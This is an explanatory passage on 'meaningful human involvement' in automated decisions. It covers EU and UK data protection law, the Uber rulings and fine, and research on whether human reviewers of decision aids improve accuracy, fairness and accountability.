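Judges and regulators who assess a human review seldom know whether the reviewer's decisions were right. A driver who loses his account, for example, can't show that he would have driven honestly if he had kept it. Judges and regulators therefore examine the review process: what the reviewer looked at, whether she could still change the outcome, and whether she had the authority to reject the system's recommendation.

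### Article 22 and the token reviewer

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. A 1995 European directive made this a general right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, kept that right as Article 22.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about a person that rely solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. Rejecting a job application can have a similarly significant effect, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

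An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be meaningful to take a decision outside the article. An employer therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by paying someone to approve every score without weighing it. The authorities also read the article as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they never object.

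In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 even harder to avoid with its ruling in C-634/21, a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. Under the ruling, a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives it "draws strongly" on it. Suppose a credit bureau gives an applicant a low score and a loan officer at the bank signs the refusal. If she drew strongly on the score, the bureau made an automated decision by producing it, even though she signed the refusal. The same reasoning might apply to the supplier of a recruitment tool whose scores employers follow closely.

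The court's phrase sets no numerical threshold, and a high rate of agreement with a score does not show how strongly someone draws on it, because she may have reached the same answers without it.

### What changed in the UK in February 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO regards this as a clarification, because its guidance had long excluded rubber-stamping from meaningful human involvement.

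The consequences changed much more than the definition. An organisation in the UK may now leave most significant decisions to software if it gives people information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive information such as health or ethnicity. An organisation also cannot justify an automated decision by a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose the law has approved in advance as being in the public interest.

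If a British employer's human review turns out to be a token, its automated decisions may therefore be unlawful only because the employer lacked the required safeguards. A German employer in the same position would also have needed one of the three grounds in Article 22.

The ICO lets employers choose between providing the safeguards and ensuring meaningful human involvement in every decision about every candidate. Some may find the safeguards cheaper, because staff have to provide human intervention only when a candidate asks for it.

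Few organisations think they make automated decisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the costs and benefits of its new guidance, cites a government survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. The figure was 10% among large firms. Many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead, and the ICO infers that automated decisions are rare because people usually remain involved.

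That inference is doubtful, because the ICO's recruitment findings show that the label is unreliable. The assessment also cites research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Those figures reflect what organisations believe about their checks, and the employers in the recruitment study had misjudged theirs.

### The ICO's criteria, applied to a red candidate

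The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), sets out five criteria for meaningful involvement. The table applies them to the manager described earlier, who reviews the candidates a tool marks green and glances at those it marks red before rejecting them.

| What the reviewer should do or have | The manager and a red candidate |
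|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where this affects the outcome | She acts in time, but hardly reviews anything |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Yes, she selects who goes forward |
| Have discretion and authority to change the decision | Apparently, since nothing obliges her to follow the rating |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Her training told her to review every score; the ICO mentions nothing more |
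| Take the relevant data into account | No, although the candidate's answers are on her screen |

A reviewer who has the authority and information she needs is still not meaningfully involved if she doesn't use them. Her employer can grant authority in a job description and train her once a year, but it can't establish in advance that she will read an application. Its written policy and her training therefore don't prove that she was meaningfully involved.

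The list is not exhaustive, and a reviewer has to meet the criteria in every decision about a person. Suppose 20 of 200 applicants are green, 60 amber and 120 red. The manager reads all the greens and half the ambers, then glances at the other 150 applications and clicks a button to reject each one. Under the ICO's approach, 50 of her decisions have meaningful human involvement and 150 are solely automated.

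People therefore pay almost no attention to candidates with low scores and focus on those with high ones. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' results or answers, and in some cases nobody intervened. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too much on scores when there were many applications.

Spot checks don't solve this. If the manager properly reads 15 of those 150 applications, her employer may learn that the tool is misreading foreign degrees, which is useful. But whatever she finds in the 15, the other 135 rejections remain solely automated because she never opened those files.

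A person must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision, and the ICO expects a record of what that person did. Typing in data for the system to assess does not count as involvement. Under the draft, organisations should take particular care over profiling, in which software evaluates a person's characteristics or behaviour, because reviewers can find its results hard to explain or challenge.

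One example in the draft sets a fairly low bar. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement, but doesn't say whether the manager asked the employee for an explanation or checked that the clock was working.

The ICO published this guidance as a draft on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May. Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, reported in August that the ICO expected to issue the final guidance that summer, so anyone relying on the criteria should check whether a final version has replaced them.

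The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the guidance will also feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The guidance is not binding, but courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases. The ICO has had a duty to write the code since 12 May 2026, but does not expect it to take effect until 2027. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming on 9 November.

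### Uber's human reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal assessed a real review process when it ruled on 4 April 2023 in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. In one case, Uber had accused four drivers of fraud, closed their accounts and ended their contracts.

According to a law firm's summary, BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber claimed that software first applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Two members of its risk team then made the final decision, Uber said, and internal protocols required them to examine facts and circumstances beyond the software's information.

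A reviewer who followed those protocols would probably meet most of the ICO's criteria. But Uber did not explain to the court how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that they had contacted three of the drivers or otherwise heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver and based its decision on the conversation.

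The court found the reviews to be little more than a "purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner, 2023). It therefore treated the three deactivations as solely automated, overturning the lower court on this point.

The remaining driver lost. Uber stated that it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed this. The court found that the interview made it sufficiently plausible that a human had really intervened.

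An interview is good evidence of involvement, but an employee might interview a driver and then follow the software anyway, or review the case carefully by studying trip records for an hour without calling anyone. The court could judge only by what Uber was able to show. Still, an interview gives the reviewer information that the software lacks, as callers did for the screeners in Allegheny County.

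The classification also affected what drivers could learn about their own cases, because the GDPR's duty to explain the logic involved applies to solely automated decisions. Uber had refused to give this explanation, citing trade secrets, but the court rejected that argument for the three drivers. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that, across the linked cases, the court granted most of the drivers' requests for information about the algorithms. The EU's Court of Justice went further in February 2025, ruling in case C-203/22 that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and must put any claim of trade secrecy to a court or regulator instead of refusing to answer.

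A driver can't see what Uber's risk team does, so he could hardly win if he had to prove that its review of his case was only a token one. The Amsterdam court instead found against Uber because the company had not shown what its reviewers did.

### The €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions in which it found no human review. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

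Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The authority found that the software had also permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated in the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions, in breach of Article 13 of the GDPR. It accepts that Uber has since stopped both violations.

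Uber disputes the decision and the size of the fine. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute suspensions. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and a human always reviewed the case before those accounts were permanently closed. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivation, which contradicts the authority's finding about low ratings. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

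The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it doesn't show how many drivers lost income to temporary blocks. The blocks were brief, which may affect the size of the fine, but a driver who can't work loses money from the first hour. Uber's denial about permanent deactivation is more important, because if it is true, people were involved in the most serious decisions. A court would then have to ask whether their involvement was meaningful, as the Amsterdam court did in 2023.

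Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by 8 October 2026, so the amount could fall. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion. The legal maximum is 4% of turnover, or about €1.78 billion, so the fine is a little under half the maximum. The same article cites a May 2026 analysis, which found that courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

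The authority found no reviewers, so its decision doesn't establish how much review would have been enough. It had addressed that question in a March 2025 draft, where it argued that reviewers must have real power to overrule the algorithm and must use that power when a case calls for it.

Another case may test decisions that nobody could realistically review one by one while passengers wait. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a collective action recorded by Rechtspraak, a foundation claims that Uber breaches Article 22 by automatically assigning rides and setting drivers' pay for each one. If the court accepts that these are significant automated decisions, better human review will hardly help Uber, and it will need one of the article's exceptions. The foundation argues that none applies.

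### A proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making those exceptions easier to use. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. It would also state that an organisation can fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

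A driver can currently argue that automation was not "necessary" for his contract because an employee could have reviewed his case. The proposal would weaken that argument. It would not settle how much an employee must do before a decision stops being solely automated, so the dispute about token review would remain.

The proposed change to Article 22 had not taken effect when the Dutch authority fined Uber. PPC Land described the legal text as still subject to change in August 2026, and in October 2026 Rijo described the existing Article 22 as the law. Organisations should not rely on the proposed wording until the EU adopts it.

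### Oversight under the AI Act and in California

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply to a decision if a human meaningfully reviews it. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, however, a system that filters job applications or evaluates candidates can count as high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision, according to National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*. An employer can't avoid the Act's duties by adding a reviewer, because providing a competent reviewer is one of those duties.

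Article 14 requires suppliers to design a system so that the people who oversee it can understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For recruitment tools and the other high-risk uses listed with them, these duties apply from 2 December 2027.

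The ICO's criteria do not name automation bias, though a reviewer trained in a system's risks should learn about it. Knowing about the bias may not help much, since the clinicians in the Beijing knee study followed wrong advice despite a warning.

A more important difference is that Article 14 concerns what a reviewer is able to do, whereas the ICO looks at what she does in each case. The manager with the red candidates could have the power to override every rating and understand automation bias, yet still reject people after a glance. Her employer's tool might then comply with Article 14 even though her rejections would still be solely automated under data protection law.

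Even a well-meaning employer may be unable to train its reviewers properly if nobody has told it the limits of the tool they use. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on tools built around another company's language model. They warn that the supplier of such a tool may lack technical information about the model, which makes it hard for the employer to oversee the tool meaningfully.

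California's rules on automated decision-making technology are closer to the ICO's approach. The state approved them in September 2025, and the duties begin on 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The manager would fail the second requirement, since she neither analyses the red rating nor reads anything else.

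### A reviewer who agrees every time

Suppose a recruiter reads every application, forms her own view and agrees with the aid 200 times in a row, because the aid is right in 98% of cases. Her override record would be identical to that of a colleague who accepts every recommendation without opening a file.

A reviewer who never changes an outcome should still count as meaningfully involved if she is ready to change one. None of the ICO's criteria sets a minimum rate of disagreement. One of them requires a review that has "actual impact on the outcome". Her review should meet this requirement even though she changed nothing, because she would have changed the outcome if she had found a reason to. The Dutch authority's draft supports this reading, since a reviewer has to use her authority only when a case calls for it.

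Her run of agreement is also not very suspicious. If she catches half of the aid's errors and never rejects right advice, she will override about one recommendation in 100. The chance that she overrides none in 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Over 1,000 cases it falls to about 1 in 23,000, so a record that long without an override would suggest that she catches far fewer than half of the errors or that the aid makes far fewer than assumed. Even then, it would not prove that she had stopped reading, because the files may contain nothing that reveals the mistakes.

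Suppose that after a year of this she decides the aid is good enough and stops opening the files. If nothing in the files shows which recommendations are wrong, her decisions will be as accurate as before, and she will save a lot of time. But under the ICO's criteria, her decisions are now solely automated, because she no longer takes the relevant data into account.

If accuracy were the law's only purpose, there would be little reason to treat these two periods differently. According to Rijo, another purpose is to keep a human answerable for decisions that change people's lives. A recruiter who has read an application can explain why she rejected the candidate, and can respond to anything unusual in it. Once she stops reading applications, she can only explain why she trusts the aid. UK law lets her employer accept this if it gives candidates the safeguards for automated decisions.

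### Review after a complaint

Many organisations let software decide and have a person review the decision only if somebody objects. In one example from the ICO's draft, a bank automatically decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and nobody reviews the result unless a customer challenges it. The ICO concludes that the decision lacks meaningful human involvement.

A right to human intervention after a decision does not prove that the decision was never automated. This follows from the rule on timing, and also from the structure of the law, because human intervention on request is one of the safeguards an organisation owes people after an automated decision. Treating the same right as proof that no automated decision was made would be circular. So Uber's point that drivers could dispute their suspensions does not by itself answer the finding that software had suspended them.

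Review after a complaint also misses everyone who doesn't complain. In the earlier hiring example, a tool may have wrongly rejected 36 good applicants. If one in ten of them objects and the reviewer corrects every mistake she sees, about 32 still lose their chance at the job. People may not object because they don't know they can. PPC Land cites survey research by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

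Fraud is harder, because waiting for a person can do harm. A bank that suspects a thief is emptying an account may need to freeze it within seconds, before an analyst can look. The bank might argue that the freeze is provisional and that the real decision comes when the analyst reviews the case the next morning. That argument is risky because, in the Uber decision, the Dutch authority treated temporary deactivations as decisions in their own right. The ICO also gives an automatic account freeze as an example of a decision that can be significant.

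The bank is better treated as making two decisions. The freeze is automated, and it is lawful if the bank has the necessary grounds and safeguards. Closing the account can be a human decision if the analyst examines the evidence before deciding. Her review the next morning can shorten the harm from a mistaken freeze, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment.

### The person who designed the system

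Someone who sets up a scoring tool can affect far more candidates than someone who reviews its results. A recruiter could raise the threshold for amber from 5 to 6 in a few seconds, which would move every applicant between those scores from amber to red.

The ICO nevertheless excludes her, because she makes her choices long before anyone applies and can't directly influence the decision about a particular person. She doesn't know that one candidate's skills test crashed halfway through, or that another has a foreign degree the tool misreads. A reviewer reading the file might notice either problem and act on it.

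But in its draft, the ICO treats a simple rule as a human decision that the system merely applies, such as when a business decides which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others. The rules on automated decisions cover only systems that evaluate or analyse personal information. An employer could probably use the same reasoning to have software reject everyone without a driving licence for a delivery job.

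The candidate without a licence then has no right to the safeguards, although nobody read his application either. One justification is that he can see exactly why he failed and easily show any factual error by the employer. A candidate with a "fit" score of 5.8 can do neither, because the score is an evaluation of how adaptable and resourceful he is.

Many real filters fall between a licence check and a fit score. For example, an employer might reject everyone who gets less than 60% in a multiple-choice test. A person chose the questions, the right answers and the pass mark, and the software only counts the correct answers. But the result is also an assessment of the candidate's ability, and the draft's examples do not make clear whether the software has evaluated the candidate or just applied the employer's rule.

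## The argument that human involvement protects people, premise by premise

Laws that require human involvement assume that people are better protected when a person considers their case before a decision takes effect. The reasoning behind this has five premises:

1. Reviewers can tell a decision aid's bad outputs from its good ones.
2. When they notice a bad output, they change it.
3. Their changes remove more errors than they add.
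4. Their changes do not make the decisions less fair.
5. The person affected can more easily get an answer, and get a mistake corrected, when a human was involved.

If all five premises are true, human involvement protects people, but policymakers have rarely checked whether they are. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills and official documents on how people should oversee such systems. The drafters often appealed to rights and dignity but seldom cited evidence that human oversight advances either. When they did cite research on how people use algorithms, they usually did so to warn that people rely on algorithms too much.

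### Can reviewers see that an output is wrong?

Suppose a screening tool misreads a foreign degree and marks a good candidate red. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four things a recruiter would need to prevent the mistake. She needs causal power, here the ability to move the candidate to the interview list. She needs epistemic access, meaning she knows enough to see the problem and what would fix it. She needs self-control, so that she can keep her attention on the task and carry out what she decides. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning she wants to prevent the mistake.

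Sterz and colleagues define a person's oversight as effective if and only if she meets all four conditions well enough for the risk involved. They based this definition on work in philosophy, psychology, law and computer science. They did not measure how many errors people who meet the conditions catch, but the list helps show where human review fails.

Whether a person notices an error depends mostly on what they can find out about the case. Allegheny County's screeners had the caller's account and could search the family's records themselves, so they had information that could reveal an error. A judge who sees only the record that a risk tool used lacks such information if nothing in the record indicates which defendants will reoffend.

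People can also feel sure without having good access. Green cites research on London police officers who used live facial recognition. They judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, although their job was to check the matches and they didn't have to follow the system.

Self-control depends on the job as well as the person. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles whose mind wanders because she has so little to do. Faas and colleagues link self-control to their advice that oversight work should offer a stimulating task and some autonomy, both of which a recruiter lacks when she is on her 150th red application.

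As one remedy, Sterz and colleagues mention software that picks out applicants whom the aid has obviously assessed fairly. The recruiter would then have fewer cases to review and could give each one more time. But if the sorting software makes the same mistake as the aid, she will never see the candidate with the foreign degree.

Reviewers can tell bad outputs from good ones in some jobs. They do this best when they have evidence the system lacked or got wrong, the knowledge to interpret it, and time to examine it. Medical specialists often meet these conditions, though even they follow some wrong advice. In hiring, nobody can say how well recruiters do this, because employers don't find out how rejected candidates would have performed.

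### Do they act on what they see?

A recruiter who notices a mistake may still not correct it. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. The ability to flag a bad rating would be another if the hiring system rejected the candidate before anyone read the flag.

Her duties can also conflict. An HR manager may have to prevent unfair rejections and also invite only the best candidates. She can't fully do both if the only way to correct an unfair rating is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Having to report every override can also discourage her from overriding ratings, partly because it adds work. Sterz and colleagues warn that she may go along with a rating she thinks is wrong if she doubts she can justify an override.

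A change in Kentucky's bail rules suggests how much fear of blame can matter. Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976. The version introduced in March 2011 had twelve questions and a maximum of 24 points (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). For example, a defendant got 7 points for being charged with a new offence while another case was pending, and 2 for a history of drug or alcohol abuse. Scores of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. Judges saw the category but not the score.

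In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, so that they would not have to pay to leave jail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. In the months before the law, 90% of cases had been low or moderate risk, but judges had released only 32% of those defendants without money bail.

The judges already knew each defendant's risk category, so the recommendation gave them no new information about him. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) found that it still raised the share of lenient decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about half. Judges released defendants without money bail more often than before if they scored 13, just inside the moderate category, but not if they scored 14.

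Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from some of the blame. A judge's mistake is visible if she releases someone who then commits a crime, but not if she jails someone who would have behaved well. After the law changed, a judge could share the blame for a released defendant's crime with the legislature. Some judges may instead have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes. In either case, they changed their decisions without learning anything new about the defendants.

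Kentucky's recommendation made judges more lenient, but a red rating probably makes a recruiter stricter, since it protects her from blame if she rejects the candidate but not if she interviews him.

### Do their changes remove more errors than they add?

A reviewer who overrides an aid may correct an error or create one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis of 106 experiments mentioned earlier, gives the broadest evidence on which happens more often. It covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision, which is the arrangement these laws are usually written for.

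Each result is given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. A positive number means that people and AI did better together.

| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| Whichever was better alone, decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Whichever was better alone, creation tasks | +0.19 |
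| AI alone, where AI was better | −0.54 |
| People alone, where people were better | +0.46 |

(In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text. The positive result for creation tasks rests on only 34 measurements and could be due to chance.)

People who had the final say made the AI's results worse on average when the AI was better alone, but when people were better alone, the combination did better than either. The difference between these two situations was much larger than the effects of explanations or confidence scores, neither of which was significant on average.

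One set of experiments changed only the task, keeping the same interface, the same pool of participants and an aid that was right 73% of the time. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right alone and 69% with the aid, so involving people raised errors from the aid's 27 in every hundred to 31. When identifying birds in pictures, people got 81% right alone and 90% with the aid, so involving them cut errors from 27 to 10. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the aid.

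Part of the average loss may be a statistical artefact. The higher of two scores in an experiment is probably inflated by chance, so comparing against it slightly exaggerates the loss. The results also varied enormously between experiments, so a particular bank or hospital can't predict its own result from the average of −0.23.

Vaccaro and colleagues have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they report 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone (−0.35). The −0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments. When they left out eight with unusual results, it shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant.

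AI agents did nearly all the work for this second analysis, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and another company's model checked further samples. They accept that these checks were small, and that different models may make the same mistakes. They also excluded simple predictive models, so we can learn little from the new figures about risk scores like Kentucky's. Still, the two analyses showed the same pattern despite using very different methods and largely separate sets of studies, which is reassuring.

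How the person and the AI divide the work may matter more than who has the final say. In the 2026 analysis, results were better when they handled different parts of a task. That comparison was exploratory, and only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts in advance. But the finding fits the Allegheny case, where only the screeners dealt with callers.

To apply these findings, an employer has to know whether its recruiters are better than its screening tool, and few employers do. Suppliers promise that their tools are more accurate than people. If that is true, the experiments suggest that a recruiter with the final say will probably make the results worse, but if it is false, she may improve them a great deal. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is little empirical research on human involvement in practice even in consumer credit,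 where lenders learn whether borrowers repay.

An error count also treats every error as equally harmful. Suppose an aid wrongly rejects 20 suitable candidates. A recruiter interviews 8 of them anyway, along with 12 unsuitable people whom the aid had rightly rejected. She has added a net four errors, but 8 people got an interview they deserved, and the other 12 interviews mainly burden the employer. Under a law meant to protect candidates, that could reasonably count as a success.

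But reviewers sometimes err against the person affected. Green cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges frequently overrode tools' recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Those defendants were worse off because a human had the final say.

### Do their changes make decisions less fair?

An aid gives the same advice about two people with the same details, but reviewers may follow it for one and override it for the other. In experiments that Green and Chen published in 2019, participants showed racial bias in how they used an algorithm's advice, according to Green's later survey. Participants were also usually wrong about when to depart from the advice.

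In Kentucky, the lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants. Albright compared defendants with identical risk scores and found that Black defendants benefited less. The main reason was that judges who handled more cases with Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation.

A gap like this can appear even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose judges in each of two counties release 30% of moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After a lenient recommendation, the rate rises to 50% in the first county and 35% in the second. If 80% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants appear in the first county, the overall rate becomes 47% for white defendants and 41% for Black defendants. An auditor who examined each judge separately would find no difference by race.

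One reason for using a score was to make decisions more consistent, and judges' discretion undid some of that consistency. This doesn't prove that the judges were less fair than the score, because two defendants with the same score may differ in ways the score misses, and the score itself may be biased.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory decision aid. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany each made twelve choices between two applicants.

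The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier done two tasks. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job, and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. Each professional's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

The researchers trained two kinds of aid to predict the applicants' results. The "fair" aid used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" aid also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. About a third of the professionals had the fair aid, a third the generic aid and a third no aid. The researchers told those with the generic aid that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

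The professionals were no less likely to follow the generic aid than the fair one. Without an aid, they favoured women. With the fair aid, this preference disappeared, and with the generic aid it turned into a preference for men. Their choices with the generic aid also disadvantaged Italians. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the fair aid did not remove bias by nationality. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and the professionals' preferences influenced their choices as much with either aid as without one.

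The generic aid had this effect even though participants chose the applicant it graded clearly higher only about 55% of the time. Their choices were therefore probably less biased against women than the aid's grades. That would be some protection, but it came from participants ignoring much of the advice, both good and bad. Most of them would have earned more by following either aid every time.

Adding up numbers is not much like a job, and a real recruiter would know more about each candidate. The "fair" aid was also fair only in the narrow sense that it ignored gender. It still used income, which differs between men and women. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a trained professional will stop an aid from discriminating, especially when warned that it might.

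In interviews afterwards, 13 participants gave a possible reason. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests above their own view of what was fair. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an aid. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, they had the power to choose differently but lacked fitting intentions, and nobody had told them that preventing discrimination was part of their job.

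### Is it easier to get an answer and a remedy?

Even if involving a recruiter doesn't make decisions more accurate or fairer, a rejected candidate might still benefit from having someone to ask why. But Green argues that requirements for human oversight often make a flawed system look safe enough to use, and then let the people who chose it blame its operators when something goes wrong.

One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The court worried that such tools could be inaccurate and biased, but it allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing as long as the judges used their own discretion and the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score never changes a sentence,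 there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's worries remain.

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his face. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. So did the police chief, who called the investigation "sloppy". The detective and the commanding officer were disciplined, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the companies had more say than the detective over whether the police used it.

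In 2019, Elish named this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

Sterz and colleagues' analysis helps explain why such blame is often unfair. On their account, a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A recruiter with two minutes per application and no idea how the tool reads foreign degrees lacks adequate epistemic access. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, suggests that people in her position feel this lack themselves. Compared with participants who had a meaningful choice, those without one felt less knowledgeable and felt that they had less to do with a crash. A token reviewer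 therefore has little reason to feel answerable for the outcome, though lawmakers may hope she will.

However, Green shows only that some officials have used human oversight to defend poor systems, not that they would have rejected those systems without it. The officials might have adopted the systems anyway and had nobody check the results. Blaming a careless detective also doesn't have to excuse the police chief. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same harm, and a court or regulator could hold both the detective and the chief to account.

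Green also argues that if policymakers don't trust an algorithm without frequent human overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. The bird experiment counts against this view. Its aid was less accurate than the people who used it, and nobody would have let it decide alone, but it still cut their error rate from 19% to 10%. A weak aid can be worth using if evidence shows that people do better with it. Green does ask for this kind of evidence before a government agency adopts an algorithm, and that demand is easier to defend than the rule about overrides.

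### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Many people who defend human involvement would say that counting errors misses the point. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects human oversight with fairness, which it takes to include accountability and empathy as well as preventing discrimination. Four reasons for human involvement could hold even if reviewers do not improve accuracy.

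Dignity is the most general premise. Green cites research in which people felt that being judged by an algorithm was dehumanising. A job candidate may feel that an employer owes him at least a few minutes of a person's attention before rejecting him. But many people care more about getting the right decision. In the medical study discussed earlier, patients preferred an AI provider to a human one when they knew that the AI had performed better. And a manager who only glances at a red rating gives the candidate no real attention, so telling him that a person considered his application would deceive him.

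The case for a hearing is more practical. A driver accused of fraud can explain an odd journey, and a candidate can explain that his skills test crashed. The explanation may reveal a mistake, and being heard can matter to people even if they lose. But a hearing requires someone who will listen and has the power to change the outcome. The person affected must also know that a decision has been made and what it was based on, and people often don't find this out when the decision is automated.

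A third reason is that any fixed rule will sometimes give an absurd result in an unusual case, and officials need discretion to depart from it. Experiments provide little evidence on this, because they rarely give people facts that the aid lacks, and because rare cases hardly affect an average. A recruiter who makes decisions slightly worse overall could still be the only person who notices that a candidate spent a two-year employment gap caring for a dying parent.

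Green accepts the value of discretion but concludes that people should decide without the algorithm when it is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of individual judgement. One reason is that people given a risk score tend to put more weight on risk and less on everything else, often without realising it. A judge who considers a defendant's whole situation before seeing the score may therefore exercise better discretion than one who starts from the score and looks for reasons to depart from it.

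The last reason for human involvement is accountability. A rejected candidate may ask why he was turned down, or why the tool keeps misreading degrees like his. A recruiter who has read his application can answer the first question and reverse the decision if she was wrong. She can't answer the second or do much about it, because her employer chose the tool and the supplier built it. Human involvement therefore improves his own chance of redress, but it does much less for other people with similar degrees unless her correction reaches someone who can change the tool.

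### What the argument still supports

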